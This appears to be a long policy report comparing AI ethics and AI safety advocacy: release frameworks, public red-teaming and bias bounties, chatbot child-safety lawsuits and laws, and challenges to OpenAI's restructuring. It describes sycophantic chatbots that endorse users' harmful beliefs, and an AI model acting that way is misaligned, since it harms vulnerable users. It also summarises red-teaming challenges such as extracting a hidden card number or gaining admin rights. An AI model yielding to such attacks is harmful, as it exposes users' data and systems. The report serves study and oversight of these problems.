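Under the companies' published rules, safety questions have more power over releases than ethics questions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards before release. Since its April 2025 revision, it has tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, but no longer persuasion. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that marked down women's job applications would be very unlikely to meet that definition.

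In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers, which brought the framework a little closer to ethics advocates' concerns. But it covers only manipulation that could cause harm on a severe scale.

Ethics questions still appear in the reports that companies publish with new models. The 2025 reports on OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 included results from the same bias test that Huang and colleagues had used. But neither company's framework set a bias score that would block a release.

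This difference has practical effects. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model after finding that its hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold, The Next Web reported. That autumn it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had failed safety tests, according to Constantin. The best-known comparable step over representation came only after release, in February 2024, when Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people because it had drawn historical figures, including Nazi soldiers, as racially diverse.

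Companies have good reason to treat the two kinds of harm differently before release, because they can retrain a biased model but cannot undo an epidemic. However, retraining the model would not give back a job that someone lost because of it. If some social harms appear only after release, companies could set thresholds for them too, and commit to withdrawing or changing a product that crosses one. DeepMind's second and third layers would be a natural basis for this.

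## Do public red-teaming events and bias bounties serve both groups?

AI ethics and AI safety advocates both have reason to want the public to test AI systems, because outside testers do not answer to the executives whose products they test. Two common methods are red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, and bias bounties, contests that pay outsiders for finding discrimination. So far, public events have covered bias and ordinary security flaws much better than catastrophic risks, and there is little public evidence that these events led companies to change their products.

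Public red-teaming events and bias bounties come from computer security. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) recounts how companies used to threaten hackers who exposed flaws, but by the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying them. People who audit algorithms for discrimination also rely on outsiders, because a company's staff may not notice a failure that affects people unlike themselves.

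### Twitter's bias bounty

In October 2020, users complained that Twitter's software for cropping photo previews tended to cut out Black people. The software predicted which part of a picture people would look at first. Twitter's own study confirmed that the software treated groups unequally, and in May 2021 the company began showing ordinary photos uncropped on phones.

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, then opened the software to outsiders. She had got the idea three years earlier at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021). Entries were open from 30 July to 6 August 2021.

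Twitter wrote in *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* that scoring was the hardest part. The rules had to be concrete enough for judges to compare entries but broad enough to cover harms nobody had thought of. Judges gave different points for different types of harm and graded each entrant's explanation as well as the code.

The winner showed that the software favoured faces that were slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned. The runner-up found that it rarely picked out people with white hair in group photos, and the third-placed entrant that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Other entrants looked at veterans and religious groups. Twitter's earlier study had not covered many of these groups, so the contest produced new findings.

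The bounty had less effect on the product, since Twitter had already begun to abandon automatic cropping. The company also promised to use the scoring rules in its risk assessments, but 15 months later it dismantled the ethics team. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but noted that the cropping software was relatively unimportant and that anyone could already test it with a dummy account. Opening the software that ranks posts or targets advertisements would have been a much bigger step. The five winners shared $7,000.

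### The 2023 event at DEF CON

Chowdhury later co-founded Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI. In August 2023 it ran the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON with SeedAI, another non-profit, and AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied language models, and Scale AI built the testing platform, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

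The White House announced the event that May, and its science office helped design it. According to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, which Mislove (2023) wrote for the science office, the organisers based the hackers' challenges on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a civil-rights document, and on the government's framework for managing AI risks. They labelled each challenge with the blueprint principles it tested, such as privacy or protection from algorithmic discrimination.

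Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states. Participants chose among 21 challenges and submitted a conversation when they thought they had succeeded. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions. That is 42%, although the slides give the rate as 45%, perhaps because some entries were still ungraded. The top three scorers each won a graphics processor worth $4,500.

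The table shows eight of the challenges, with success rates from ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found*.

| What the participant had to make the model do | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | Over half |
| Get some mathematics wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Grant administrator rights at a fictional company | 1,378 | Over half |
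| Describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| Claim that some group of people is less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |
| Misstate American law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority inconsistently through overcorrection | 191 | 40% |

These rates suggest that making the models express open contempt for a group was harder than making them state something false. They do not measure how often chatbots fail in normal use, because people submitted only the conversations in which they thought they had made the model fail.

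The credit card challenge attracted more conversations than the three challenges on demographic bias, which together accounted for about 10% of the total. A hackers' conference probably drew people who enjoy extracting secrets, and a leaked card number is easier to recognise than a stereotype.

None of the 21 challenges specifically concerned weapons of mass destruction or AI escaping human control. The closest were the challenge on administrator rights and an open-ended one about eliciting any harmful response. Leaving out weapons was sensible, since a successful entry could have shown strangers dangerous instructions. But it means the event brought AI ethics together with cybersecurity more than with AI safety.

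The organisers reported in 2024 that chatbots easily accepted a user's mistaken beliefs. When asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, one model described the country's "large reserves of high-quality iron ore", though Qatar is not a significant producer. Ordinary users could therefore mislead themselves without trying to attack the model. When users were aggressive, the models mostly matched their tone and occasionally calmed things down.

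OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' summary, which acknowledges that the published conversations do not identify the company behind each model, so readers cannot tell whose product failed. A comparison between companies would have been uneven anyway, because some supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied systems with extra filters. Staff from Google and Cohere, two of the companies under test, co-wrote the report, which describes its analysis as independent.

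### Later events

The 2024 event at DEF CON was "less flashy and more procedural", according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The setting was meant to resemble a professional evaluation. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a prizewinner explained that participants looked for major flaws in a language model rather than single bad answers.

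Humane Intelligence used the 2023 conversations to set up a programme of bias bounties. Its software also supported a regional contest in Singapore on 5 November 2024. Teams from Asian countries spent two hours testing models in their own languages and in English, then two hours looking for cultural bias. Annotators judged the flagged conversations as they came in, according to a report from the University of Tokyo (2024). Singapore's government published the results in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). Although the title refers to safety, both rounds dealt with harms that ethics researchers study.

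Other organisers also chose testers for their local or professional knowledge. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes how Google and its partners worked with communities in sub-Saharan Africa to look for harmful pictures from image generators. In Tulsa, Oklahoma, SeedAI and Black Tech Street combined testing with practical uses of AI in Black residents' lives. The AI Democracy Projects had state and local election officials check five models' answers about voting.

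The 2023 event covered discrimination and security in one competition, but organisers have since tended to specialise. In March and April 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute and the company Gray Swan ran a separate contest, the largest of those closer to safety advocates' concerns. It tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, for 44 harmful behaviours and paid $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models misbehave, of which 62,000 succeeded.

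Singh and colleagues cite a post in which Anthropic found community testing better for breadth than depth. A Singaporean student can recognise a local stereotype at once, but judging whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon takes rare expertise and a secure setting.

By 2026, watchdogs included outside testing in their ratings of AI companies. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing". Such testing need not be public, since companies often invite the testers themselves.

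### From finding to fix

Suppose a student at a public red-teaming event tells a chatbot about a woman who is a hospital's chief surgeon, and the chatbot keeps calling her a nurse. Several people would have to act before the problem went away.

1. The student submits the conversation.
2. Graders compare it with the challenge's definition. At DEF CON, a false statement based on a demographic assumption counted, so the student would earn points.
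3. The organisers send the data to the company, as Mislove said they would in 2023.
4. The company's staff look for a pattern. "You cannot make a policy on one example," an industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues, so staff collect similar cases and check whether they fit a known type of harm.
5. The company chooses a remedy. It might change a filter, add hidden instructions to users' requests or train the model a little further. It is unlikely to retrain the whole model, which costs millions of dollars.
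6. The company tests the remedy and tells the student what it did.

Outsiders can't force the company to take the last three steps, and they usually can't see what happens during them. Companies rarely told even the consultants they had hired what became of their findings. One consultant said it "wasn't clear what could be changed or would be changed".

The remedy can also go wrong, as when hidden instructions meant to reduce bias led Gemini to generate images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. The developers who know how to correct a model also may not control how a customer adapts it. If the hospital's software supplier had trained the chatbot further on its own records, the original developer might never see the error.

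### Protection for independent testers

People who test AI outside organised events risk losing their accounts or being sued. Companies' terms of service forbid many harmful requests, such as asking for hate speech, even if the tester only wants to measure how a model responds. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) mentions other suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection.

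They published their paper on 5 March 2024 with an open letter asking AI companies for two promises:

- A legal safe harbour. The company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. It would not be the only judge of good faith.
- A technical safe harbour. The company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, would offer an appeal against suspension, and would let independent reviewers help decide who gets access.

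In return, researchers would respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days. The promises would cover any flaw, including bias, copyright infringement and help with weapons. They could not protect anyone from prosecution, so someone checking whether an image generator produces illegal pictures might still be committing a crime.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter. On the ethics side, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a non-profit that helps communities deal with flaws in AI, supported it and cited the Algorithmic Justice League's earlier work on bounties for algorithmic harms. The paper's 23 authors also included technical researchers who study how models' safeguards fail. None listed Redwood Research, METR or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an affiliation, so the letter connected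 ethics advocates with technical safety researchers more clearly than with the movement worried about loss of control.

OpenAI made the clearest change. After reading an early draft of the proposal, it extended its legal protection for security research to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the limits remained vague. In the post that released the letter, Longpre and colleagues noted that Cohere permitted stress tests and adversarial attacks if testers reported flaws properly, but made no explicit legal promise. They did not credit their proposal for Cohere's policy. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* concluded that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection.

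Leading companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to report flaws. Almost a year later, few had done so, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) found in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* that terms still varied substantially among Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025.

Later proposals are meant to standardise the process. Sven Cattell of AI Village and two colleagues have proposed coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security in which whoever finds a flaw tells the company first and publishes only after the company has had time to respond. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* gives companies ready-made wording that exempts good-faith research from their terms of service, but it binds only those that adopt it.

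Coordinated disclosure, which delays publishing a flaw to give the developer time to fix it, could serve both groups. The delay might make it harder for criminals to exploit a dangerous flaw, and users would still learn of a bias once it was published. But the approach works less well for AI than for ordinary software, because an AI flaw may have no complete fix.

### Publicity, missed harms and unpaid work

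Critics say that public red-teaming can become "security theater", a show of caution that changes little. A community college student who took part at DEF CON feared that companies were "just harvesting data" while looking good. Chowdhury, one of the organisers, reasonably argued that public events bring in a wider range of perspectives than a typical professional team. The organisers also released the conversations for others to study, and some students planned to start AI projects afterwards. These are real educational benefits, but companies would have to report what they changed to answer the complaint about follow-up.

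Public red-teaming events can also miss harms that appear only in ordinary use and biases that show up only across many answers, as they did with DeepMind's Sparrow. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) adds that small changes in test conditions can produce very different results, and that long exchanges with users are hard to recreate. The organisers reply that large collections of conversations help separate common failures from rare ones. That is true of failures participants look for, but a fixed list of 21 challenges steers participants towards harms the organisers already know about.

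One practitioner compared red-teaming to a rapid COVID test: a positive result probably means there is a problem, while a negative one settles little.

The complaint about unpaid labour is harder to dismiss. The three prizes at DEF CON in 2023 were worth $13,500 in total, or about $6 per participant, and the companies received data that could improve their products. Twitter had defended its bounty as a way to reward work that people had previously done for free, but most entrants still got nothing. Participants valued spending time with experts and having the chance to learn, though, and SeedAI paid for students' travel. Paying everyone would not necessarily make the work fair, since companies have often paid very little to the crowdworkers who test their models.

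Singh and colleagues, from Data & Society and ARVA (a partner in the 2023 event), object that companies invite the public to judge finished systems but give them no part in deciding what to build. A bounty for Twitter's cropping software, for instance, let people show whom it cut out of pictures, but Twitter had decided on its own to let software crop their photos. Singh and colleagues still do not want to abolish public testing.

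## How did child safety and chatbot harms become a shared campaign?

When outsiders find problems through public tests of AI, companies decide whether to fix them. After several teenagers who had confided in chatbots died by suicide, their parents went to courts and legislatures, which can compel a company to act. AI ethics and AI safety organisations joined them. In September 2026 they won a broad child-protection law in California, eight months after a deal between OpenAI and one of the campaign's leaders split the coalition.

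### Two lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a companion chatbot, the kind that can keep up a relationship over many conversations. It ran on Character.AI, an app where users talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October.

Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbot's output. In May 2025 the judge rejected this defence and let the case go ahead on the theory that the chatbot was a defective product, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for California legislators. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Because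 of the settlement, no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. The judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. Their claims in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Under strict product liability, they must prove that a defect in ChatGPT caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless.

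The Raines also allege that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI responded that day with a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. The Tech Justice Law Project, one of the family's two legal teams, later endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

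In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', to be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July there were about two dozen cases. Lawyers expected at least 50, and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

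### Why the issue suited both groups

AI ethics and AI safety advocates both usually have trouble pointing to a victim. An applicant rejected by biased software may never find out why, and the catastrophes that safety advocates fear have not happened. The chatbot cases had named children, grieving parents willing to testify, records of the conversations, and an obvious company to hold responsible.

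The chatbots' behaviour also fitted both groups' explanations of how AI goes wrong. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model trained this way can learn to agree with a user who is mistaken or in despair, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The Assembly committee cites Cheng and colleagues, computer scientists at Stanford, who found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers.

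A safety researcher would see sycophancy as a clear case of a system pursuing the wrong target. An ethics researcher would add that companies profit from it, because Cheng and colleagues also found that people trust a flattering chatbot more and want to use it again. The two may disagree about whether a company made a mistake or accepted a known harm, but both can support a rule against sycophancy.

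### One bill signed, one vetoed

California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots in 2025. Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to AI and remind them every three hours to take a break. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's much stricter AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or hold sexual conversations.

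Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored AB 1064. Its *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* reported that more than two dozen organisations supported the bill. They included the Tech Justice Law Project and Encode, a youth-led group that also campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI.

SB 243 lost some supporters as legislators weakened it, for instance by removing a requirement for outside audits. Common Sense Media and another advocacy group, Tech Oversight, shifted their support to AB 1064. A technology trade association that had opposed SB 243 ended up supporting it, CalMatters (2025) reported.

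On 13 October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. He feared AB 1064 might effectively ban minors from using chatbots, but promised to work on a new bill. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

Newsom also signed a less-noticed law that matters to both ethics and safety advocates. It stops anyone who develops, alters or uses AI from avoiding liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously (California Governor's Office, 2025). Gebru and colleagues had insisted in 2023 that builders, not their machines, were accountable. The law would also apply to an AI agent that caused damage its developer never intended.

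### The deal that split the coalition

Common Sense Media next planned to put stricter rules to California's voters in November 2026. OpenAI proposed a rival ballot measure that largely repeated existing law. Under the terms of both measures, the one with more "yes" votes would win, according to CalMatters (2026). OpenAI could therefore have defeated the stricter measure without persuading anyone to vote against it.

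On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the act would require companies to use technology to identify children and ban them from manipulating children through emotional dependency or simulated romance. It would also give parents more control and end advertising aimed at children. This was a real concession from OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed AB 1064 months earlier. Steyer said he would use any political tool available to get most of what he wanted for children.

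His allies had not taken part in the talks. In February, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California sent legislators a letter objecting that the measure would protect children only from "severe harms", which left out emotional distress, and would exempt AI companies from existing consumer laws. Any later change would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature. CITED's director, John Bennett, suspected this was why OpenAI wanted a ballot measure, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

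The split was not between AI ethics and AI safety groups. On 12 February, Encode and Fairplay, a children's group, welcomed OpenAI's decision to drop the measure and promised to fight any bill that resembled it (Fairplay, 2026). In March, the Electronic Privacy Information Center joined a letter that said "A company with this record does not get to write the rules" and asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure "fully" (EPIC, 2026). OpenAI therefore does not seem to have withdrawn it formally.

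The coalition divided over how much a quick result mattered. Common Sense Media had just lost its bill to a veto and faced an expensive campaign against one of the world's richest AI companies. Its allies cared more about who wrote the rules and whether legislators could tighten them later. They also had less to lose from refusing, since Newsom had already promised to work on a bill.

### Adam's Law

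The legislature then took up the issue with SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, which built on the framework of the abandoned measure. By July, Common Sense Media, CITED and Encode supported the bill, as did the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an ethics organisation that also wanted to stop companies from training models on children's conversations. The committee's list of supporters included none of the five prominent ethics organisations missing from the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

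The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The table compares the bill with the allies' main complaints about the ballot measure, using the summary in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

| Complaint about the ballot measure | Adam's Law |
|---|---|
| It covered only "severe harms" | Companies must take reasonable measures against romantic roleplay, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates children, as well as self-harm content |
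| It limited families' ability to sue | Families can sue over several kinds of violation |
| Changing it would take a two-thirds vote | It is an ordinary law, which a simple majority can amend |
| A company and one advocacy group had settled it between them | Three legislators wrote it after months of talks with families, advocates and companies |

The allies gained a lot by holding out, but the deal they rejected may also have helped them. OpenAI had publicly accepted age checks, parental controls and limits on advertising, so opposing those measures a few months later would have been awkward. OpenAI eventually endorsed the bill.

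Companies still influenced the text. July's draft required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm. The final law requires notice only when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or the company knows that the child has already self-harmed. Anthropic avoided the law's duties altogether because it does not allow users under 18, according to Forlini (2026) in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*.

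Most of the coalition therefore stayed together when OpenAI offered its concession. Common Sense Media left to make a deal, but within six months it was supporting the same bill as the coalition, though this does not mean that they trusted each other as they had before.

### Bills in other states and in Congress

New York's legislature passed a chatbot bill based on AB 1064's language, and two children's groups made their support for SB 1119 conditional on borrowing from it. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that Google has helped write state chatbot bills while trying to exempt some of its key products.

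Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbot companies verify users' ages. Encode had earlier organised support for two federal bills against sexual deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN and DEFIANCE Acts. It listed Common Sense Media, Public Citizen, the conservative American Principles Project and a software trade association among its partners.

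The table shows where organisations from each group stood on the main proposals.

| Proposal | AI safety side | AI ethics side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1064, California | Encode in favour | Tech Justice Law Project in favour | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, California | Encode against | Electronic Privacy Information Center against | Abandoned in 2026 |
| SB 1119, California | Encode in favour, but wanted it stronger | Center for AI and Digital Policy in favour, with changes | Signed in September 2026 |
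| Federal deepfake bills | Encode in favour | Center for AI and Digital Policy in favour | TAKE IT DOWN became law in 2025 |
| Florida AI Bill of Rights | Humans First in favour | No prominent supporter | Passed the state Senate; the House speaker refused a vote |

### The dispute over age checks

To treat children differently, a company needs some idea of who is a child. Digital-rights groups fear that companies will find out by making everyone upload identity documents. Spitfire News points out that hackers have already stolen such data on tens of thousands of people, and that a database linking names to internet use would threaten anonymity. Humans First, a campaign group, was backing a Florida bill that would probably require age checks, even though nearly everyone at a meeting it held in New York raised a hand when asked if mass surveillance worried them.

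Another objection is that restrictions can cut young people off from information they need. The Electronic Frontier Foundation made this argument against AB 1709, a California social media law that Newsom signed the same day as Adam's Law. The group called the bill "well-intentioned, but deeply flawed" because its definition of addictive features was so broad that it would in effect ban under-16s from social media, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

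Adam's Law replies that companies will rely on a "privacy protective" signal. Under a 2025 California law, whoever sets up a phone or computer enters the user's age, and the device then sends apps only the user's age bracket. Nobody has to show an identity card. This answers much of the privacy objection, but a child who sets up a phone can lie about their age.

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that companies can also avoid the question by applying the child protections to everyone. Oakland Privacy, a local digital-rights group, had asked legislators to cover all users from the start. Some of the protections would suit adults, who can also be in crisis or fall for flattery, but others, such as time limits that only a parent can lift, would make little sense for them.

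### Why safety organisations joined, and what critics suspect

Several organisations whose main concern is advanced AI now campaign on children's safety. The Future of Life Institute launched an $8 million advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, on 9 February 2026 to build support for state and federal regulation. It partnered with Florida's governor in March. In July it announced a $550,000 grant for a project on "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" to the Institute for Family Studies, which had endorsed its declaration.

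Humans First began inside the Center for AI Safety and is now independent. It held nine town halls in the first weeks of March 2026. Its organisers include Joe Allen, who had attended the New Orleans meeting; Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump; and Alexander McCoy, who recruits on the left and spoke of "weird bedfellows". At the New York meeting they discussed people's everyday worries about AI but also warned that it could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone.

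Children's safety is popular, which helps explain the interest. Hardin reported that in polling on the Pro-Human AI Declaration, 77% of Americans agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment, second only to the 83% who wanted humanity to stay in control of AI.

Critics suspect that some campaigners use child safety to pursue other aims. Spitfire News notes that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, heavily implied that the bill was meant to keep children from learning about transgender people online. A Humans First organiser had praised Blackburn's plan for AI. Left-wing campaigners might therefore help pass a law that officials they distrust would enforce.

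Others have called the Center for AI Safety and similar groups a "smokescreen" for large AI companies, which could use warnings of extinction to get the policies they want. The groups deny this. Humans First also asks politicians to pledge not to take money from 11 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, a pledge that a front for the industry would be unlikely to seek.

Safety organisations seem to hope that concern for children will build support for limits on advanced AI, since they campaign openly for both. Their concern for children can still be sincere. Encode worked for laws against sexual deepfakes, although such laws do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, and it opposed OpenAI's ballot measure when accepting the deal would have been easier. A better test of their sincerity will be whether these organisations help to enforce child-safety laws once the publicity fades.

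### What changed for children and for advanced models

The companies began changing their products before Adam's Law was passed. A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI said it would let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' and receive alerts if ChatGPT detected acute distress. Character.AI announced a ban on under-18s in October 2025, after several lawsuits. Meta and Google also added protections for teenagers. The timing suggests that lawsuits and bad publicity did more than legislation to prompt these changes. Companies can quietly reverse voluntary changes, but Adam's Law makes many of the protections compulsory.

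Nobody yet knows how well the laws work. SB 243 does not require companies to start filing annual reports with the state until July 2027.

The gains for the safety of advanced models are indirect. Adam's Law requires independent audits, a system for reporting incidents, and a risk assessment before a company releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. Safety advocates want the same measures for frontier models. The law defines companion chatbots broadly enough to include ChatGPT, so some frontier developers will have to build these procedures. But these will focus on harm to children, and a company could comply fully without checking whether its model helps people make weapons or evades human control. Anthropic, a leading frontier developer, is exempt.

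Newsom signed separate AI auditing laws, which Anthropic supported, the day before he signed Adam's Law. The state must write rules for independent organisations that evaluate the safety risks of AI models, and keep a register of auditors with no financial ties to the companies they audit, according to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). There is no sign that the child-safety campaign led to these laws, but the Assembly committee had suggested that chatbot audits follow the system set out in two auditing bills then pending. If the state does this, auditors checking chatbots for harm to children could work under the same standards as those checking frontier models for catastrophic risks.

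## Have the two groups challenged AI companies together in court and before regulators?

The families who sued over chatbots could point to a death, but advocacy organisations can rarely show that an AI company has injured them, so they need other legal grounds. In the dispute over OpenAI's structure they relied on charity law, and well-known people from both AI ethics and AI safety signed the same letter. In November 2026 four nonprofits used California's unfair-competition law to ask for a freeze on more powerful AI. None of the four is an AI ethics research organisation, but they include a children's group and a consumer group, which are now arguing in court that companies may lose control of their models.

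### What OpenAI owed the public

The open letter Not for Private Gain (2025) sets out the history. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and donors gave it $130.5 million. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, under the control of the nonprofit's board and with a cap on investors' profits. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The new company would run the business, while the nonprofit would own some of its shares and fund work in health care, education and science.

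Charity law restricts such deals by requiring a charity to use its assets for the purpose for which it received them. A state's attorney general can sue a charity that does not. OpenAI has its assets in California and is incorporated in Delaware, so both states' attorneys general, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, could intervene.

Suppose tests suggest that a finished model might help someone build a weapon, and that a six-month delay would cost billions of dollars. Under the old structure, the directors had to delay if humanity's interests required it, and the attorneys general could sue them if they did not. Under the December 2024 plan, the directors could have weighed the lost revenue against the danger. Only shareholders, who would usually gain from a release, could have sued over that choice.

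### Two coalitions

Public Citizen asked California Attorney General Bonta to investigate OpenAI's nonprofit status in January 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Group Wants California AG to Investigate OpenAI's Nonprofit Status* (2024). A year later, a group of Californian foundations and community organisations sent him San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), whose signers included the heads of LatinoProsperity and the Asian Law Caucus. They wanted Bonta to block OpenAI's restructuring unless its charitable assets were "valued appropriately and reserved for public benefit", according to San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI's Charitable Assets*. Their model was California's earlier conversions of health-care nonprofits, which created foundations that still serve the public.

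On 9 April 2025, about 60 organisations, including labour advocates, turned the request into a formal petition that Bonta would have to answer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). The coalition called itself EyesOnOpenAI.

Not for Private Gain followed later that month. People close to AI safety led it, including former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, two Encode staff members, and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, and several law professors signed it.

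Three signers clearly came from AI ethics: Margaret Mitchell, Marc Rotenberg, and Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Mitchell's signature is the most surprising, because in 2023 she criticised both Hinton and the pause letter that Russell signed. Gebru and Bender, who had rejected the pause letter with her, did not sign this one, and neither did the AI Now Institute or the Distributed AI Research Institute.

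The signers wanted OpenAI to keep a legal duty to the public that officials could enforce. They quoted OpenAI's own warnings about catastrophe, but people could support the request without sharing those fears. It fit Mitchell's long-standing view that the people who build AI are accountable for it.

The two coalitions disagreed about whether money could solve the problem. EyesOnOpenAI wanted the public to get full value for the charity's assets, so a large enough payment might have satisfied it. Not for Private Gain argued that no price could make up for losing control. It compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

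There is no public sign that the coalitions planned their campaigns together. They had different leaders and wrote separate texts, though Not for Private Gain's organisers later thanked EyesOnOpenAI by name. The separation may have helped, because OpenAI could not have satisfied both coalitions by paying more money.

### OpenAI's reply and the subpoenas

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company after all, but that the cap on profits would be removed. Ten days later OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that its charitable mission was still its "North Star" and that it had changed its structure in the face of "intense competition". According to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, the company admitted that nonprofit oversight had put off investors. It also devoted much of its letter to Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing to stop the restructuring,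 and treated its other critics' interests as if they were his.

OpenAI then used its defence against Musk to demand documents from those critics. In 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including Encode and the San Francisco Foundation, so both coalitions were affected. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing them. It had some reason to ask Encode, which had filed a brief supporting part of his case. But Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena that also demanded his private messages about California's bill on frontier models.

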